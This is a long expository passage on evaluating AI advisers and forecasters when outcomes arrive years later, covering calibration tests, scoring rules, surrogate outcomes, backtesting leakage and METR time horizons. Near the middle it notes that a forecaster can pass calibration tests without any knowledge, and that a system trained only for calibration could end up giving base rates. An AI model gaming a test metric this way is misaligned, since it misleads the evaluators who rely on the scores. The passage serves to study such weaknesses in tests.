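Many positive results about learning agents assume *recoverability*, which means that however badly an agent has acted, it can still eventually do about as well as if it had acted perfectly from the start. This assumption holds for a shop that tries a bad window display for a day, but not for an investor who loses everything and can never borrow again.

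*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the need for some such assumption with a choice between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No agent can guarantee a good result, but one that chooses badly still counts as asymptotically optimal, because all its actions from then on are equally good.

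Regret is a stricter measure here if it compares the agent's rewards with what was possible from the beginning. Leike and colleagues proved that their agent's average regret shrinks to zero if the environment is recoverable and later rewards lose value in a suitable way. Without recoverability, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), even an agent that knows its environment and maximises discounted rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to time. For example, suppose an agent values a reward at each step half as much as the same reward one step earlier. It can choose between a reward of 1 now with nothing afterwards and a reward of 0.4 at every step. The second option is worth only 0.8 to it (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 and so on), so it takes the first and has earned 1 after 1,000 steps instead of 400.

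Another solution is to let the agent ask for help. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help shrinks to zero. This approach is safe only if the mentor avoids disasters.

Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result and give a rate of convergence. Their agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, and it asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar ones. Its average regret relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. But the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is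 10, so this rate would be of little use to an evaluator with a deadline.

### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

Developers often plot a system's performance over time and treat a flat stretch as a sign that it has settled, but the plot covers only the past. A theorem that the system converges covers the whole future, if its assumptions hold, but may not give a date by which the system will have settled. Even with both, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether it has settled yet. For example, a logical inductor's price for a provable statement could stay near 30 cents for years before rising towards $1.

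Suppose one program fails on cases 10, 100 and 1,000 and never again, while another fails on cases 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on forever. An evaluator who stops after 9,999 cases sees the same three failures from both, and none in the last 90% of the test, so the evaluator cannot tell which program will fail again. A theorem that the failure rate approaches zero would not help, because it would be true of both programs.

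Some curves flatten because of how people calculate them. If a system gets 9,000 of its first 10,000 cases right, its running average is 90%. If it then breaks and fails the next 100, the average falls only to 89.1%. On most charts that would still look like a plateau, although an average over just the last 100 cases would fall to zero.

A flat curve can also hide steady progress. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an AI agent must get all of them right to pass. If errors on different steps are independent, its chance of passing is its accuracy on a single step raised to the tenth power:

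| Accuracy on each step | Chance of passing the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

In a test of 50 such tasks, an agent whose success rate on each step rose from 50% to 60% would have about a 70% chance of scoring zero both before and after the improvement. An evaluator could easily conclude that the agent had stopped improving, and be surprised when it passed a third of the tasks after its success rate on each step reached 90%. Scoring the individual steps would have shown the improvement.

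A plateau is better evidence when the evaluator has a separate reason to expect the system to stay the same. If a developer has stopped changing a program and the evaluator draws test cases at random from a fixed pool, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds whether or not the curve looks flat.

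## Can a forecaster with no knowledge pass a long-run test?

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right. Evaluators can only judge probabilities over many forecasts, and a natural test is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. But someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test and many others like it.

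### Why calibration looks like a good test

An evaluator can check calibration without knowing the true probabilities or assuming that the days are independent or the climate is steady. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) recounts the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 proof that anyone who always reports the true probability, given everything that has happened so far, will be calibrated in the long run, and so an honest expert will pass the test.

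To measure calibration, an evaluator groups the days by forecast and compares each forecast with the fraction of days in its group when it rained. The calibration score K is the average squared gap between the two, counting every day equally, so a perfect score is 0.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show what this score misses with an example in which it rains every other day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
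|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry |
| Forecaster A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both forecasters have a perfect calibration score after six days. But B always forecasts the *base rate*, the overall share of rainy days, which doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

### Scoring rules that reward knowledge

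The *Brier score* distinguishes the two. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened that day, with rain counting as 1 and a dry day as 0:

B = (1/t) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Forecaster A is exactly right every day and scores 0, while Forecaster B is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.5² = 0.25.

The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who says so has an expected score of

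0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Saying 50% would give 0.25, and saying 100% would give 0.30. Some sensible-looking scores don't favor honest forecasts in this way. If evaluators used the plain gap instead of its square, as in the earlier example of combining advisers, the honest forecaster would lose 0.42 on average and one who exaggerated to 100% would lose only 0.30.

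The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement score*, which measures how mixed the weather was among days with the same forecast. B's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement, because B gives wet and dry days the same forecast. A third forecaster who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated, and still has a Brier score of 0.0625, much better than B's.

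Miscalibration is also easier to repair. A user can replace each forecast with how often it has rained on previous days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by about the whole calibration score, whatever the weather does. It would not help with B's forecasts, because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. But it is hard to decide where to set the pass mark, because if rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even a perfect forecaster will score about 0.25 in the long run, the same as B.

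### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Forecaster B had to know the base rate, but some tests don't require even that. One such test only compares the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster who starts with 50%, then says 100% whenever the average forecast so far is below the share of rainy days, and 0% whenever it is above. This amounts to forecasting yesterday's weather with complete certainty. After 1,000 days, the average forecast will be within 0.05 percentage points of the share of rainy days. But if it rains every other day, every forecast after the first will be wrong.

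Calibration is harder to fake, because the tester checks each forecast separately. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. So no forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be sure of being calibrated.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can be calibrated whatever the weather. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts chooses the weather, as long as the opponent doesn't know the result of that day's random draw. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true, and that it took seven years to appear in print.

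Hart gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game:

1. *The game.* For a fixed number of days, a "rainmaker" chooses the weather, possibly at random, and the forecaster chooses among 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster wants the forecasts to be as well calibrated as possible.
2. *An easy case.* Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. The forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day and round it. On days with a 70% forecast, the true chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, it will rain on between about 60% and 80% of them, so the forecast is off by at most about 10 percentage points.
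3. *The minimax theorem.* The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game where players may randomise, this is enough to guarantee a single strategy that does equally well against every opponent.
4. *The conclusion.* The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

A game of matching pennies shows how the surprising third step can work. In this game, one player tries to match an opponent's coin. If the player knows how often the opponent plays heads, they can win at least half the time by always playing the opponent's more frequent side. If they know nothing, they can still win half the time on average by tossing their coin.

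Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Other researchers have found explicit methods, some very simple. Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap down to 1/N. An ignorant forecaster can therefore expect an average gap of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, and at most 5 after 8,000. Researchers are still improving on this rate, most recently in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026).

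### Which other tests have the same weakness

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test with a fixed deadline that reliably passes a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni later dropped the deadline. Their theorem covers a single forecaster who faces no limits on computation, and it has three conditions:

1. *The test accepts the truth.* Whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
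2. *The test uses only the record so far.* The tester looks at the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, but not at what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
3. *The forecaster knows the test.* If the tester picks a test at random, the forecaster knows the odds of each.

Under these conditions, for any δ above zero, an ignorant forecaster has a random strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever happens. Collecting more data does not change this. The proof again uses a minimax argument. By the first condition, a forecaster who knew the process could pass by reporting it, so some random strategy does almost as well against every process.

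A fixed pass mark on the Brier score doesn't meet the first condition. If the tester requires a score below 0.1, a true expert on coin tosses will fail, so the theorem doesn't apply. The tester could try to be fairer by comparing the actual score with the score that the forecasts imply. An honest forecast of p implies an expected score of p(1 − p), so a true expert's actual score should come close. But a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass this test by always saying 50%, because the implied and actual scores are then both exactly 0.25, whatever happens.

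A tester can avoid the second condition by demanding a complete theory in advance, including claims such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after too". *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing forever. However, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that an ignorant forecaster can very probably avoid rejection until any date chosen in advance, even when the tester has the complete theory. This holds for any test that accepts the truth. Asking for a complete theory therefore doesn't guarantee that an evaluator with a deadline will catch an ignorant forecaster.

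Keeping the test secret can help, since no random strategy can pass every test of this kind at once. But choosing the test at random isn't enough if the forecaster knows each test's probability of being chosen.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Feinberg and Stewart propose a test called *cross-calibration*, which compares two or more forecasters on the same events. Suppose one forecaster keeps giving a 40% chance of rising unemployment when another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one of them will fail. A true expert passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. When a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails under all but a topologically small set of possible processes, though that set is not necessarily improbable.

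Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler comparison. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and picks the one with the larger product. For example, suppose it rains on 70 days out of 100. One forecaster said 70% every day and the other said 50%. The ratio of their products is

(0.7/0.5)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.5)³⁰ ≈ 3,700

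in favour of the first. An ignorant forecaster can't reliably beat a true expert in this way unless the forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods, in which case they are nearly as useful.

The main drawback is that at least one of the forecasters has to know something. If both are ignorant, one of them will usually still have the larger product. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test that two ignorant forecasters can both pass only on a small set of outcomes. But it fails some true experts, and it works only if the ignorant forecasters do not coordinate their random choices.

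### Limiting the theories or the computing power

A tester can also refuse to consider some theories. Suppose everyone knows that a machine fails either 10% or 90% of the time. An ignorant forecaster must pick one rate, and cannot guarantee much better than an even chance of being right. But the tester could soon learn the true rate by watching the machine. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that when the permitted theories are this limited, the tester may not need an expert.

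Broader limits on which theories are allowed don't always help. For example, an ignorant forecaster can still delay rejection if the tester allows only theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter. Excluding theories whose probabilities stay close to 50% does work, because the tester can then require a theory to make the observed outcomes much more probable than coin tosses would. No ignorant forecaster can be sure of meeting this requirement. However, the tester also excludes honest experts on nearly unpredictable events without testing their theories.

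In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) restrict experts to theories that can be learned from data, which include most standard statistical models. The expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A true expert passes this test and a forecaster with no knowledge cannot cheat it, but the date may fall after the evaluator's deadline.

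The third approach relies on limits to the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed tests that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving very hard problems. In one test, the outcomes may spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. The forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and the forecasts had given them a probability below, say, 5%. A true expert rarely fails, because events with a true probability below 5% rarely happen. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to give at least 5% to the correct factors of any number that might appear. Anyone could then find those factors by drawing about 20 guesses from the forecasts and checking each by multiplication. Much of modern encryption depends on very large numbers being impossible to factor quickly.

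Fortnow and Vohra seem to go too far when they suggest that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting. Their tests catch ignorant forecasters only if the world sometimes produces such complicated sequences. Checking ordinary calibration doesn't protect an evaluator from ignorant forecasters, since simple programs can pass that check.

### Testing the ten-year adviser

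The research funder from the earlier example has three months to accept or reject an AI adviser. Its possible tests differ in how far an ignorant adviser could exploit them:

| Test | Could an ignorant adviser be sure of passing? |
|---|---|
| Calibration of seven-day forecasts | Very nearly, if answers arrive one at a time and the funder allows a wide enough margin |
| A better Brier score than the base rate on seven-day questions | No |
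| A better Brier score than the funder's human advisers on the same questions | No, if some of them are well informed and the AI cannot see their forecasts first |
| Calibration of ten-year forecasts | No answers arrive during the trial |
| Success of the research directions it ranks highest | Few or no answers arrive during the trial |

If the seven-day answers arrive in batches of several hundred, Foster and Vohra's guarantee no longer applies directly, because it relies on the forecaster seeing each answer before making the next forecast. But if about 30% of the questions in every batch turn out to be "yes", the adviser can still be well calibrated by using a cruder trick and forecasting 30% for every question.

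That trick would give a Brier score of about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the funder should require a clearly lower score. The funder could then reject an honest expert because the questions were unpredictable. This would usually be a small loss, since such an expert's forecasts would be no more useful than the base rate. It might still be a loss because, as Olszewski and Sandroni note, people who learn that events are unpredictable can stop wasting effort looking for patterns.

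Calibration would be a doubtful test of the ten-year forecasts even after ten years. Dawid's result assumes that the expert takes each outcome into account before making the next forecast. If the adviser gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events that all depend on the same recession, nearly all or nearly none of them will happen, and the adviser will look badly calibrated even if 30% was right.

All these theorems concern what a forecaster could do if it set out to pass a test. They do not show that any actual AI system forecasts this way, and a system may be well calibrated because it knows a lot about the events. But a developer who trains a system only for calibration could produce an uninformative forecaster without intending to cheat, because always giving the base rate would meet that target. Training the system on the Brier score would reward it for telling likely events from unlikely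 ones.

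## Can early measurements stand in for late outcomes?

When an outcome is years away, an evaluator can measure something sooner and use it to predict the outcome. Medical researchers call such a measurement a *surrogate*. For example, a cancer trial may track the size of tumours instead of waiting to see how long patients live. AI evaluators use similar substitutes when they estimate how well a system will do on ten-year forecasts from its results on ninety-day ones, on future questions from its results on past ones, or on month-long projects from its results on tasks that take an afternoon.

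### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these drugs prevented deaths. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, researchers gave 1,498 patients flecainide, encainide or a placebo. Each patient had survived a heart attack within the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour.

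The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients who took them died. If the researchers had counted only extra beats, they would have judged the drugs a success. They stopped using both drugs in 1989 after an early look at the results. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that a follow-up trial of another drug ended in 1992 for the same reason.

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules out this kind of failure. Write A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the late outcome. Prentice's condition is

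P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

This condition means that once a doctor knows the surrogate, the treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome. In the heart trial, two patients with the same number of extra beats would have had the same risk of death, whether or not they took one of the drugs. That was false, because the drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the condition requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no unmeasured factor to influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, if damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and death, suppressing the beats would leave the danger in place. A surrogate can therefore be strongly correlated with an outcome and still be misleading. Similarly,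 a change to a website may increase how much people use it this week but reduce how many stay.

### Combining many early measurements

Economists often have several early measurements and no single one that captures the whole effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining them into one prediction of the late outcome. Suppose a government wants to know whether a job-training scheme helps people to be in work nine years later, and has data on the first six quarters (a year and a half). It also has older records that cover the full nine years for other people. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

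| Quarters worked, out of the first six | In work nine years later, from old records | Share of trainees | Share of control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 or 4 | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 or 6 | 70% | 40% | 20% |

The second column is the *surrogate index*. Averaged over each group, it predicts that 56.5% of the trainees and 50.5% of the control group will be in work after nine years, so the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

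Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job training experiment in California. They found that data from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited the full nine years. An early estimate can be more precise because it excludes chance events in later years. But a standard error measures only random error, so it would be just as small if the old records were misleading.

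*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method:

- *Unconfoundedness.* In the experiment, people who received the treatment must not differ from the others in ways that affect the results, after allowing for known characteristics. Assigning the treatment at random ensures this.
- *Surrogacy.* The early measurements together must satisfy Prentice's condition. It would fail if the scheme paid employers to keep trainees for exactly 18 months.
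- *Comparability.* The early measurements must predict the late outcome equally well in the old records and in the experiment. It could fail if the old records came from an economic boom.

Researchers can check a surrogate index by waiting for the actual outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this for a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those calculated with the actual revenue. But when the researchers chose whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months alone, the results were not detectably better than the company's existing practice. Some companies use an even simpler surrogate, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). They multiply an experiment's effect after about a week by a conversion factor.

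The research funder could treat the AI adviser's ninety-day score as a surrogate for its ten-year score. But a surrogate index requires past records of both scores, and no AI system of this kind has a ten-year record. The funder could use records of human forecasters, but would then have to assume that accuracy declines over longer forecasts in the same way for people and AI systems. The ninety-day score may also be a poor surrogate if the developer trained the adviser specifically on ninety-day questions, because that could raise the early score without improving the ten-year forecasts.

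### Does skill at ninety days carry over to ten years?

There is little evidence about how well people forecast ten years ahead, mainly because few researchers have collected forecasts and waited. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is an exception. In a 2005 book, he found that 284 political experts forecast worse on average than simple statistical rules. In 2023, he and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly, which should make them easier than most to forecast that far ahead.

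AI systems have been forecasting for a much shorter time. In October 2025, the ForecastBench leaderboard showed a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for expert human forecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for question difficulty. Its organisers projected from the trend that models would match the experts in late 2026. The models in that comparison are now more than a year old.

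How strongly short-range scores support a claim about ten-year forecasts depends on why the forecaster does well. Suppose an adviser knows that the oil price is unusually high, and that the gap from its normal level shrinks by 1% a day. After 7 days, 93% of the gap is left, and after 90 days, 40%. After ten years almost nothing is left, so this knowledge doesn't help with a ten-year forecast. Suppose instead that the adviser knows a country has an unusually old population, and that this gap shrinks by 1% a year. After ten years, 90% of it remains. An adviser with only the first kind of knowledge could still get excellent short-range scores.

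A poor short-range forecaster can also be right about the long range. For example, someone who is very bad at predicting next month's weather can still be sure that in London ten years from now, July will be warmer than January. A poor short-range score therefore doesn't prove that an adviser has no long-range skill, though it is a good reason to want other evidence.

The funder can learn more by comparing the adviser's advantage over the base rate at 7, 30 and 90 days. If the advantage has disappeared by 90 days, the funder has little reason to expect one at ten years. If it has barely shrunk, that is encouraging, especially for slow-moving subjects. But going from 7 to 90 days lengthens the forecast only about 13-fold, and going from 90 days to ten years lengthens it about another 40-fold. The trial would support a claim that the adviser is well informed and handles probabilities sensibly,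 but a claim about its ten-year accuracy would depend mostly on the funder's beliefs about how predictable the subject is.

### Testing a forecaster on the past

In a *backtest*, the evaluator asks the system to forecast events that have already happened, as if it were an earlier date, and scores the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways this can go wrong.

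The simplest problem with testing a system on past events is that it may already know the answer. Developers publish a *cutoff date* for each model's training data to warn users that the model may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that it knows nothing later. Models that search the web can also find later information, because search engines often get dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, restricting the results to pages from before that month. One result that the search engine dated to January highlighted the prize.

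Search results can reveal the future even when every page is correctly dated, if the search engine ranks pages using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who saw those results could guess that something important would happen there.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so any answer known in 2025 must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had closed early in this way and so needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had closed by the test date. Evaluators can avoid this problem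 by using only questions that would have been settled by the test date whatever the answer.

Questions that evaluators write from news reports after the events have a different bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. On one such dataset, simple classifiers got more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right by using patterns in the questions. Many questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

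Many outcomes can also depend on one event. Suppose a backtest starts just before an election that either party is equally likely to win, and contains 1,000 questions about the following year. Each has a 90% chance of a "yes" if party A wins and a 10% chance if party B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that A will win and says 90% every time:

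| Forecaster | Score if A wins | Score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler on A | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler does much worse on average but has an even chance of an excellent score. If another system gambles on B, one of them will rank first whoever wins. Adding questions that depend on the same election doesn't help. Testing over five separate periods, each with its own starting date and uncertain event, would leave a gambler only about a 3% chance of guessing right every time.

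A system may copy people's forecasts from prediction websites, so a claim that it matches human forecasters can be circular. A benchmark's questions may also cover an unrepresentative mix of topics. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, more than half of about 6,400 questions concerned security and defence, mostly because of one database of armed conflicts.

Paleka and colleagues do not show that any published result would be worse without these problems, and they consider ForecastBench less affected by leakage than other datasets. Researchers can also try to correct for leakage, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does with its adjusted scores. But backtesting is particularly hard for ten-year forecasts. The adviser would have to know nothing that happened after 2016, and a new model trained only on older text would be a different system. Fifty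 years of history also contain only five separate ten-year periods.

### From short tasks to long ones

Evaluators also extrapolate from performance on short tasks to performance on long ones. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The system itself may finish them much faster.

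METR times people on each task and averages their successful attempts. It then runs the AI system several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects how capable the system is, and β how quickly its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If the 50% horizon is two hours and β is 0.6, the horizon falls to 24 minutes for 80% success and about 36 seconds for 99%. The two-hour figure alone is therefore a poor guide for a buyer who needs near-perfect reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

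Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take roughly 22 months for horizons to reach tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours. It would take about 43 months at the rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, which was one doubling every seven months.

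People who extrapolated these trends have often underestimated progress. Researchers testing what models can do without writing out their reasoning predicted that horizons for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In 2026, the same researchers' *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

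Cotra also reported that the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason the interval is so wide is that METR's January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could be wrong by more if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

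### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaces log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, and fits one curve for all the systems.

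The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people half an hour were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Their curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

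The corrections are largest for systems from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, suitably rescaled, instead of its horizon, the result almost matched METR's chart.

The finding matters more for extrapolation. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily beyond that. If difficulty again barely rises between week-long and year-long tasks, systems could progress from one to the other very quickly. If it rises steeply, the same progress in ability would extend the time horizon much less.

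Horizons on software tasks also don't transfer directly to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer, but very different horizons. For questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in these fields, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

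### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

All these extrapolations start from a score on some set of tasks, and they fail if the score doesn't reflect the ability in question. Psychologists call the match between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure *construct validity*. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. From 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

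| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark measures this ability | 53.4% |
| Some or all of the data come from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| The paper compares models using statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Even among the papers with definitions, 47.8% defined something on which researchers disagree, such as harmlessness. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. More recent benchmarks may also be better, but the main weaknesses are too common for these caveats to account for them.

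The choice of questions can limit what a score predicts. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators, where the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such questions does not show how it would do with larger numbers. Evaluators can look for such problems by checking whether scores on a benchmark rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and not with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 benchmarks.

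Comparing scores with performance in real work is a more direct check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

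Naam's benchmark figures are partly extrapolated from a different index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, a fixed factor estimated from this year's models would be too small for next year's, and an evaluator who divided benchmark horizons by it, much as companies do with their one-week results, would overestimate performance in real work.

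## Can consistency or agreement replace known answers?

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other and whether other systems give the same ones. Both checks give results immediately, even for ten-year forecasts. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistency and agreement are much weaker evidence that the answers are right.

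### How a contradiction proves an error

Suppose an AI adviser gives a 60% chance that a country will join a trade agreement by 2036. In a separate conversation, it gives a 50% chance that the country won't. By these forecasts, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the country joins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and later pays out exactly $1, for a guaranteed gain of 10 cents. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

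*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases a general consistency check on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability exactly when no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. Logical induction applies a related idea to mathematical statements.

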